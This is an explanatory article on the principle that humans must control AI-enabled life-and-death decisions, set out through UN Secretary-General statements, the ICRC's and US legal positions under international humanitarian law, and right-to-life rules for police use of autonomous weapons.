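# Human control over life-and-death AI decisions: the principle in UN and international law and how it is applied

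## What the UN Secretary-General said and what the terms mean

Human control over life-and-death decisions is the principle that a person must decide whether to use lethal force, no matter how much of the preparation a computer does. It applies most directly to war, where armies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets and, in some weapons, to strike them. The best-known wording comes from António Guterres, UN Secretary-General since 2017, who set out the principle in two statements in 2025.

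The earlier one, *Secretary-General's message to the Inaugural Global Conference on "AI, Security and Ethics"*, went to a Geneva meeting organised by the UN's disarmament research institute. Guterres wrote that life-and-death situations "must never be left to chance, code, or corporate interest" and that humans must always keep control over "decision-making functions". He said AI applications in recent wars had already defied the laws of war and harmed civilians, but he made no specific demand of states.

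The demands came on 24 September 2025, in a speech to the Security Council. UNRIC (2025), the UN's information centre for Western Europe, quotes the central sentence: "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions." According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, Guterres then asked for four things:

- States must preserve human control and judgement in every use of force.
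- They must ban lethal autonomous weapon systems that operate without human control.
- They should conclude a legally binding instrument on such weapons by 2026.
- Until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans must make any decision to use them.

These demands differ considerably in scope. "Every use of force" covers an airstrike that officers plan with the help of software, and arguably a single rifle shot. The ban covers one class of weapon, and its wording could mean either that all lethal autonomous weapons lack human control and should be banned, or that only those without human control should be.

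His earlier statements show his position developing into a firmer programme, though they do not settle the question. The UN published his 2018 speech to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, as *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*. In 2019 he repeated the phrase "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" to the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the UN text of that message, he added that he knew of no state or armed force in favour of fully autonomous weapons that could take human life. In May 2025 he told a meeting in New York that there was "no place" for lethal autonomous weapons in the world, as UN News reported in *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025).

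In 2019 Guterres objected to machines that take lives without human "involvement", and in May 2025 to machines that do so without human "control". The difference matters because a soldier who only switches a weapon on is involved in what follows but may control very little of it. In July 2026, in the speech that the UN released as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he spoke of "control and judgment". He also extended the principle beyond war in that speech, saying that in justice, healthcare and policing, machines can inform but humans must decide and answer for the decision.

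Guterres has made two joint appeals with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the laws of war. In October 2023, in *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they urged states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. For all other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long forces use them, on the targets, and on the scale of force. They described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that must not be crossed. In August 2026 they renewed the appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing that line. States missed the deadline, and at a CCW conference in November 2026 they gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, without committing to make it binding.

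### What weight such statements carry

Guterres's statements on the subject do not bind any state. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, publish reports and press governments to act, but he cannot make law. Governments openly disagree with him. At the September 2025 debate, the United States' representative rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

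A treaty is legally binding, but only on the states that join it. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, so it does not bind them. Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026, and its effect would depend heavily on which states joined.

Customary international law binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject, with a narrow exception for those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Much of the law on the conduct of war is customary, including the prohibition of weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target.

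General Assembly resolutions carry less legal weight, because on matters such as this one they are recommendations. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, backed a call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, five against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstentions. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that such votes can be evidence that a customary rule is forming. Yet it found that a long series of resolutions against those weapons fell short, because too many states had opposed them or abstained. The October text had few opponents by comparison, but it called for talks and did not declare existing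 autonomous weapons illegal, so even a unanimous vote would have proved little about the present law.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on all members. The United States and Russia, two of the states that voted no, hold vetoes there.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, limits how and against whom the parties to a war may use force. Its main texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols, and customary rules fill many of the gaps. Attackers must strike only military targets (distinction), refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military gain (proportionality), and take feasible care to spare civilians (precautions). No IHL treaty names autonomous weapons other than mines. But the rules apply regardless of the technology used, as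 the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains, and the states parties to the CCW reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to these weapons.

Human rights law protects individuals in both peace and war. Its central rule here is the right to life, which under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 means that no state may take a life arbitrarily. This rule applies to police officers and border guards, whose work mostly falls outside IHL. In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said that states must protect their populations' right to life by curbing the spread of potentially lethal weapons for unauthorised use, as Common Dreams reported in *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. He considered a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target human beings the most effective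 way to do this.

Guterres has sometimes described existing law as stricter than the ICRC does. In December 2024 he told the Security Council that no country should use military AI in ways that violate IHL or human rights law. According to UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, he counted "relying on AI to select or engage targets autonomously" among the violations. The ICRC holds that IHL already forbids some autonomous weapons, chiefly those whose effects the user cannot predict or limit, and permits others under tight constraints. The case for a new treaty would be weaker if the law were as clear as Guterres suggested. The joint call of 2023 was instead based on the observation that, without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how the general rules apply.

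### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, movement, weight or radar emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim therefore sets off the attack, and the user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or where and when. Some loitering munitions work this way, circling over an area until they detect a military radar or a tank, then diving on it.

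Most armed drones do not fit the definition. UN News illustrated *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) with a picture of an armed MQ-9 Reaper, which is remotely piloted. Drones of this type may have an autopilot, as the ICRC notes, but human operators select the targets and fire.

Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person. Israel's Lavender is the most discussed example. Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия* (2026) relays reports by +972 Magazine and the Guardian that Lavender allowed the Israeli army to find and track thousands of targets in Gaza that the army linked to Hamas. Even when such software sends its output straight to a weapon's crew, the ICRC does not classify the result as an autonomous weapon as long as a human makes the decision.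 Guterres's proposed ban would therefore not apply to Lavender, but his demand for human control in every use of force covers it.

Some weapons do not fit neatly into these categories. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that human operators had directed the drone towards the station and that AI on board had then picked the specific target, probably the propane tanks. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. This drone was therefore autonomous if its operators had chosen only an area for it to search, but not if they had chosen the station as the target and the software only refined the aim.

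### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on the subject classifies weapons by the human's place in a "loop", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, gave definitions that are still used. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

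The US Department of Defense has its own names for the same arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the department's directive on autonomy in weapons distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons (in the loop), human-supervised autonomous weapons (on the loop) and autonomous weapons (out of the loop). Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the directive also uses "autonomous weapon" as a broader term that includes the supervised kind. The ICRC's definition also includes supervised weapons, because they still select their own targets unless an operator intervenes.

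These labels have no agreed legal standing, and they describe a weapon's design better than how it is used. An operator who has two seconds to veto a strike still counts as "on the loop". Human Rights Watch dealt with this by counting a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop. Official wording can also mislead. US policy requires "human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means that a human must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously without a person approving each strike.

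### Old weapons that already select targets

None of these definitions mentions AI, and weapons that meet them long predate the current debate. The simplest example is a landmine, which, once laid, is set off by a footstep or the weight of a vehicle with no human on the loop. The ICRC calls mines unsophisticated autonomous weapons and treats the harm they have done to civilians as a warning.

Ship-defence guns, or close-in weapon systems, are more complex. An incoming anti-ship missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so once they switch the gun to automatic mode, it detects the missile, tracks it and fires unless they intervene. Air-defence systems like these generally run on simple, rule-based software. They are much less troubling than mines because they attack objects that are almost certainly military, usually where there are no civilians, and a person supervises them in real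 time.

Whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends on how the term is defined. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters in August 2026 that armies already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The ICRC's definition includes mines and ship-defence guns, while the primer's refers to machines that identify and destroy targets using computer algorithms. According to Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, experts had not confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly as of August 2026.

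Guterres's ban could be read as covering every weapon that selects its own targets, or only those that operate without human control. The broader reading would require navies to give up these guns, their last defence against missiles, and he has not asked for that. Gisel said outright that the ICRC does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons, only the unpredictable ones and those that target human beings. The joint appeals call for restrictions as well as prohibitions, which makes sense only if some autonomous weapons remain lawful. The narrower reading therefore fits his record, and under it the scope of the ban depends on what counts as human control.

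## Why the laws of war need a human to judge an attack

Whether international law already requires human control over life-and-death decisions depends mostly on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and contains the main rules on attacks. About 175 states have joined it. The United States, Israel and India have not, but the ICRC regards the three duties described here as customary law as well, and the US military lists them in its law of war manual. None of the treaty's articles mentions human control, but they call for judgements about each attack, and all sides accept that people must make them. Governments and lawyers disagree about how far in advance, and in how general terms, a person may make these judgements.

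### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An enemy tank almost always meets both conditions. A hotel may meet them while troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge may meet them only because the enemy is about to cross it.

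Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, or whether a building such as a school is in military use, the attacker must presume that they are protected. The attacker therefore has to judge what the target is doing and what destroying it would achieve, and has to do so close enough to the strike that the judgement is still correct when the weapon hits.

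Once a target has passed that test, proportionality applies. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, then weigh them against each other, although they have no common unit. Both forecasts depend on time and place, because people come and go around a target and its military value changes during the campaign. The ICRC also counts indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to a city's essential services, if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. The rule concerns what the attacker expected at the time, so the number of civilians actually killed does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

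The main list in Article 57 sets out what these duties require of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and when several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Even after the order is given, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

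People do the planning and deciding. A computer can calculate parts of a plan, but it has no legal duties and no court can punish it. Switzerland read the phrase as a matter of military rank when it joined the protocol, declaring that the list bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above. It later withdrew that reservation. In 2019 the CCW's experts agreed that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines", a conclusion that the United States cited in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The ICRC likewise holds that the people who use a weapon must comply with the law, and that the weapon itself cannot.

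### Why the ICRC says the attack begins at activation

The ICRC has given the most detailed account of what this means for autonomous weapons. Its argument starts from what the user knows. A soldier who fires a guided missile at a lorry has chosen that lorry, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has chosen only a target profile.

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves unclear when an attack begins, and how many attacks there are, if a weapon searches for an hour before it strikes or strikes several times. The ICRC treats each selection and strike of a target as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that after activation the weapon can operate without them. It also cites the CCW's rules on landmines, under which several duties that normally govern attacks apply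 when soldiers lay the mine, before anyone steps on it.

If the attack begins at activation, the user has to judge all the strikes before any of them happens. The ICRC says that commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for every reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances. A commander might be able to do this for a ship's gun that fires for a few minutes at fast objects coming in from the open sea, but nobody could do it for a weapon that roams a city all day. The ICRC concludes that the assessment is possible only under strict limits, including on area, time and the number of strikes. It also wants to limit the types of target, which follows most directly from Article 52.

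The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Suppose an army borrows the bus at 9:00 to take troops to the front. While it carries them, its use can make it a military objective. At 9:10 the enemy launches a loitering munition with a target profile that fits large vehicles on that road. The soldiers get off at 9:30. At 10:00 the bus passes under the munition carrying ordinary passengers, and the munition strikes it.

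The commander may have judged the bus correctly at activation, but fifty minutes later the judgement was wrong. The sensors could not detect the change because the bus had the same shape, size and heat as before. Its legal status depended on who was on board and why, which a target profile can hardly capture. An operator watching the bus might have seen the soldiers leave, and would then have had a duty under Article 57 to call off the attack.

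A tank would normally have been a lawful target at both times. For this reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Sensors can also recognise these more reliably. An enemy submarine differs from a merchant ship in its sonar signature and shape, whereas a utility truck that soldiers have taken over looks much like the trucks civilians use to flee.

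The restriction does not solve the problem of proportionality, because even a tank may be standing beside a clinic when the weapon detects it. The ICRC accepts that a commander who sends loitering weapons against several radars to disable one air-defence system may weigh each strike in light of the whole operation. If the strikes are not linked in this way, each must be proportionate on its own.

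The ICRC says that neither a self-deactivation mechanism nor a good sensor is enough to meet the duty to take precautions. If another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, or would leave time to warn civilians, the commander may have to use it instead.

### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, regardless of the particular attack. These are weapons that, in normal use, cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. A common example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which was too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Article 51 separately prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which soldiers can carry out even with an accurate weapon if they fire it blindly into a town.

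The ICRC argues that some AI-based weapons belong in the prohibited category. Engineers train machine-learning systems on examples and often cannot say which features of an image led to an output. If the user cannot understand, predict or explain what will trigger a strike, the ICRC considers using the weapon equivalent to firing blind. It worries more about systems that keep learning after activation, because they may come to apply force in ways the user did not foresee. The weapon that strikes may then differ from the one the state examined in its legal review. The ICRC has a similar concern about swarms, because interactions between their members can produce behaviour that a commander can forecast only as a range of probabilities.

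This argument is strongest for weapons that change themselves. It is weaker for a system that stays fixed after training, because the legal tests are whether users can direct the weapon and limit its effects. Extensive trials might show that they can, even if nobody can explain individual outputs. Explanations are still useful in war, because the enemy tries to deceive sensors and conditions differ from those on the test range. Someone who does not know how a system recognises tanks will find it hard to predict when it will fail to recognise them.

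*Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a US working paper for the CCW's experts, states that a weapon would appear to be inherently indiscriminate if its autonomous function behaved erratically and struck civilian objects at random. It treats rigorous testing as the way to find out whether a weapon does this, and does not require that anyone be able to explain how the system reaches each result.

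### Why the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC has asked states since 2021 for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One reason is that the problem with the bus becomes harder when the target is a person, because a person's legal protection can depend on intention and can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he steals them for personal gain, but if he steals them for the enemy, he is a lawful target during the theft. A sensor would register the same movements in both cases.

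Surrender is also difficult to judge because no single sign of it is agreed in law. Some states, including France and Belgium, take a white flag to mean surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, take it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise both hands may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help.

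An army that used such weapons in large numbers could also breach Article 40, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. A swarm that could not recognise surrender or injury would keep striking people who were already out of the fight.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using weapons of this kind would not carry a significant risk of violations. That is a good reason to write a new rule, but the ICRC does not say that existing law prohibits every such weapon, and its wording leaves an exception possible. The ICRC (2021) also gives an ethical reason: a person can decide to spare someone whom the law would allow them to kill. Nobody can make that decision once a target profile determines who dies.

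In 1997 states banned mines that a person sets off, but not mines designed for vehicles. The ICRC's proposed clause follows this precedent. It would ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The draft that experts were considering in Geneva in July 2026 contained neither this ban nor the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature.

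The ICRC's proposed distinction between people and objects would considerably reduce the risk of unlawful killing, but it would still allow an autonomous weapon to kill the crew of a tank. A tank's status is more stable than a person's, but its crew may also want to surrender, and a target profile based on the vehicle's heat and shape would not detect that. The ICRC acknowledges that attacks on vehicles and aircraft with people inside may raise some of the same ethical concerns.

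### The case that IHL does not require human control

The United States has set out the opposing case most fully. Its *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) makes the basic claim that no specific provision of IHL prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons. Its 2024 submission adds that navies and armies have for decades used systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which can select and engage incoming missiles, without legal controversy. US officials argue that a weapon does not have to be capable of legal reasoning, because IHL binds people. According to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the user does not have to program the weapon to assess whether a target is a military objective, and can comply by simpler means, such as programming it to operate only within certain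 boundaries.

The 2019 US paper explains how a commander could fulfil all three duties without knowing the specific target. It compares autonomous weapons with anti-tank mines, which soldiers might lay across a mountain pass without a particular tank in mind. Its main example is a system that protects a base or vehicle by shooting down incoming projectiles. The commander observes distinction by intending to strike only such projectiles and by using a system that reliably does so. For proportionality, the commander assesses whether activating the system would pose an excessive risk to civilians. The commander can reduce that risk by using rounds that destroy themselves in flight, warning civilian aircraft and monitoring the system, and these measures also count as precautions. The United States also rejects the ICRC's starting point, arguing that "mere activation" might not be an attack.

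In 2023, the United States and six other countries proposed draft articles under which combatants who rely on autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is likely to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. These criteria would count against attacking the borrowed bus with a weapon whose profile could not distinguish soldiers from civilians if the commander had time to use something else. But they might allow a commander to send an autonomous weapon against requisitioned trucks, which are military only by use, on a road with no civilian traffic. The ICRC's proposed restriction would forbid that attack.

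The United States also objects to the word "control". An operator might control every part of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgement, pressing the button reflexively whenever the system recommends a strike. Taking control away can also serve a person's intentions, as in the US example of an aircraft system that takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent and then returns control to the pilot. The objection exposes a weakness in rules that require only that a person approve a strike. It does not show that judgement is possible without control, since a commander who notices a mistake needs some means of correcting it.

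The humanitarian argument goes further by implying that IHL may favour autonomous weapons. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. US aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons need fewer and smaller warheads. In its 2019 paper, the United States suggested that a commander might have to use an autonomous system as a precaution if it distinguished targets better than a minefield or artillery fire would.

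But much of this evidence concerns precision, which does not require autonomy. People chose the Thanh Hoa bridge as the target, and the bombs' guidance helped to hit it. The ICRC made this point in 2021 and argued that the proper comparison is between people who use weapons against targets they choose and people who use weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. Its further claim that autonomous weapons make the existing difficulties worse is too general, because a gunner aiming by hand could hardly stop a fast incoming missile. The 2018 paper's example of the CBU-105 also supports the US side better than the bridge does. This bomb releases smaller munitions with sensors that seek out armoured vehicles, whereas an older cluster bomb would scatter unguided ones. Whether autonomy protects civilians therefore depends on the weapon that the army would otherwise have used.

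Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war and former US Air Force lawyer, defended a similar position in 2013 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. He argued that critics had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be used lawfully where there are no civilians, such as in a desert or at sea. In Schmitt's view, people exercise judgement when they decide how to program the weapon and whether to launch it, and the law does not require them to approve each strike. He accepted that the duty of precautions would forbid using an autonomous weapon when another available weapon would better protect civilians without reducing military advantage. The ICRC draws much the same conclusion from Article 57.

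Russia also opposes new rules. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) traces Russia's position to the guiding principles that the CCW's experts adopted in 2019 and to a Russian working paper of March 2024. Reuters reported in March 2026 (via ThePrint) that Russia and the United States both consider existing law sufficient.

Russia nevertheless accepts a role for human control. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law, and said that each state should decide on the forms and methods (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

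### What the treaty text supports

The United States is right that no article names human control or forbids a weapon from selecting targets. But Articles 51 and 57 concern what attackers verified, expected and decided, so the text does not support the stronger claim that IHL is concerned only with results. A weapon's excellent record would not excuse a commander who launched it without asking whether civilians were nearby. Somebody has to make that judgement, and if nobody will intervene later, activation is the last opportunity to do so. The US paper of 2019 comes close to conceding this. It questions whether activation is an attack, yet it has the commander weigh the risk to civilians "from the activation of the weapon".

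The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful has less support in the treaty text. Article 57 requires attackers to verify targets as far as feasible, and Article 51 refers to expected harm, so neither requires certainty. Armies lawfully fire artillery and long-range missiles at places the crew cannot see. The ICRC softens its demand by counting only reasonably foreseeable changes and by asking elsewhere for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects.

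The two sides still differ over how to count the harm. Suppose a commander expects a weapon to make ten unrelated strikes, nine on isolated radars and one on a radar beside a clinic. If the commander weighs the total risk of activation against the total advantage, the nine strikes on isolated radars could make the tenth seem acceptable. The ICRC would require the tenth to be proportionate on its own. The words "concrete and direct" support the ICRC's position because they tie the advantage to a particular attack. But ten parties to the protocol, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, have declared that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. Nobody has settled how large that whole may be.

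A reason to cancel an attack can "become apparent" only to someone who is watching, but Article 57 does not oblige the attacker to watch every weapon until it hits. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands soon after firing. A loitering munition may search for much longer, which gives circumstances more time to change. The longer the search, the stronger the case that feasible precautions include watching the weapon and being able to stop it.

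In 2025 the chair of the CCW's expert group asked states whether international humanitarian law always requires human control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise that control indirectly beforehand, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* leaves room for the second answer, since it calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. The treaty text also fits the second answer better. It requires a person to judge the attack on adequate information, not to approve every strike, and that person may make the judgement before activation if the relevant facts are likely to stay the same.

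### The Martens Clause

Campaigners who believe that the law already forbids machines to take life often rely on the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Martens proposed it when delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. It kept people in cases the treaty did not cover under the protection of the "laws of humanity" and the public conscience. Later treaties, including the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, repeat the clause. Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate both standards.

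Lawyers disagree about what the clause can do. Some read it only as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties don't cover an issue. Others use it to interpret unclear rules, and some treat it as an independent source of prohibitions. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but did not use it to declare those weapons illegal in all circumstances. Schmitt regards it as a safeguard for gaps in the law and sees little gap here, because treaty and customary rules already govern attacks.

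The United States uses the principles behind the clause as a guide when no specific rule applies. It argues that these principles can favour autonomy, because if a new technology protects civilians better, using it is probably more ethical than refusing to. The ICRC's legal paper does not cover the clause, so the paper's argument from activation does not depend on it.

Public conscience is also hard to measure, and the October 2026 vote for negotiations did not declare the weapons illegal. The clause is therefore more useful as a reason to make a new rule than as a substitute for one. In 1995, states made a new rule for blinding laser weapons, prohibiting them in a CCW protocol before any army had used them on the battlefield.

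## The right to life and the use of force by police

Police officers must follow stricter rules on killing than soldiers do. These rules derive from Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary killing. More than 170 states have joined the covenant, including the United States, Israel and India, which are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Governments may suspend some of the covenant's rights in an emergency, but never the right to life.

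### Arbitrary killing in peace and in war

The covenant does not define "arbitrary". The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the covenant, interpreted the word in 2018. According to its *General comment No. 36 (2019)*, a killing can be arbitrary even if national law authorises it, for example because it was unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate. The committee's interpretations do not bind states, but courts and governments give them considerable weight.

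Article 6 continues to apply in war, but the Committee considers that lethal force consistent with IHL is generally not arbitrary. A soldier may therefore shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, whereas police may not shoot a sleeping murderer, because he threatens nobody at that moment. An attack that is indiscriminate or launched without precautions violates both Article 6 and IHL.

Outside armed conflict, the detailed rules on police use of force come mainly from two UN documents, the 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Neither is a treaty. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016, brought their requirements together in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014).

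In Heyns's account, potentially lethal force is necessary only if nothing less would work, the officer uses no more force than the threat requires, and the threat is immediate, which he described as "a matter of seconds, not hours". Necessary force must also be proportionate. Even if shooting is the only way to stop a fleeing thief, the police must let him go if he endangers nobody. The underlying rule, which Heyns called the "protect life" principle, is that an officer may intentionally take a life only to save another.

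Police must also plan operations so that such a choice is less likely to arise. In 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar, wrongly believing they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers acted in good faith, but found that the poor control and organisation of the operation violated the right to life. By the same reasoning, a police chief who sent out an autonomous weapon would have to answer for sending it, whatever happened afterwards.

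### One encounter, second by second

Suppose an officer answers a call about a man with a kitchen knife outside a block of flats. He is standing alone, ten metres from her.

| Time | What happens | What the officer must judge | What sensors could register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The man holds the knife at his side and mutters. | Does he threaten anyone yet? If not, she may not shoot. | A person, a knife, a distance of ten metres |
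| 5 seconds | She tells him to drop it, but he does not react. | Is he defying her, or is he deaf, ill or unable to understand her language? | No movement |
| 10 seconds | He walks towards her. | Can she retreat behind her car, keep talking or use a stun gun? | A distance of six metres, and falling |
| 15 seconds | A woman comes out of the door beside him. He turns to her and raises the knife. | Is he about to stab her, and would anything short of a shot stop him? | A second person, one metre from the knife |
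| 17 seconds | The woman says his name and he drops the knife. | Is the threat over? If so, the officer must hold her fire and get him help. | A knife on the ground |

A weapon's target profile could be a person with a knife within two metres of another person. A computer would measure that distance faster and more accurately than the officer. But a weapon with this profile would also fire at a man passing a knife to his wife at a barbecue. Adding a raised arm to the profile would prevent some mistakes, but it would not show whether the person intended to stab anyone or would stop at the sound of a familiar voice. The officer might lawfully shoot at fifteen seconds, and she might be wrong to do so, but she would at least be considering those questions, which determine whether lethal force is necessary.

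The machine's presence could also change the man's behaviour. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out that people may not know how to act in front of an armed robot, and that the robot could mistake their fear for aggression. It also argues that machines are unlikely to defuse a standoff as a human could. That forecast is less convincing now that AI models can interpret speech and video, hold a conversation, and be installed in an armed robot. But a police force would still need evidence that the model could interpret the behaviour of frightened, drunk or mentally ill people reliably enough to be given control of a gun.

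Robots have one real advantage over police officers, who may shoot because they fear for their own lives, in that a robot can wait. In a United Nations report of April 2013, Heyns acknowledged that a robot could move closer to an unidentified person and fire only if fired upon, where a frightened soldier might shoot at once. The "protect life" principle would require a police robot to wait in this way, since nobody may kill a person merely to save a machine. Human police do not set a high standard either. Heyns cited an estimate that police killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about one in every 25 violent deaths, some lawfully and some not.

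### Heyns's reports and General Comment 36

Heyns presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British campaign group Article 36, this was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Heyns asked every state to suspend certain work on the weapons, including their development, while governments discussed them. This was partly because a weapon's risks are hard to know before it exists, and once it exists, the people who have invested in it may block controls.

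The United Nations report calls for a pause but also recognizes possible advantages of the weapons. Heyns wrote that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, and could leave a digital record that helps investigators. He thought they might be able to comply with IHL in some situations but not in others. He was more doubtful about policing because human rights law is stricter. He also warned that governments could use the weapons to suppress demonstrations, since robots do not question their commanders.

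In August 2014 Heyns addressed policing directly in another United Nations report, which describes products that companies were already developing or selling. They included a South African drone for controlling crowds, a US drone designed to fire an 80,000-volt dart at intruders, and a German system that released tear gas automatically if people ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. Heyns asked whether unmanned weapons, and autonomous ones in particular, could be lawful in policing at all. He argued that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each person's situation and intentions, and that unmanned systems generally cannot make an arrest.

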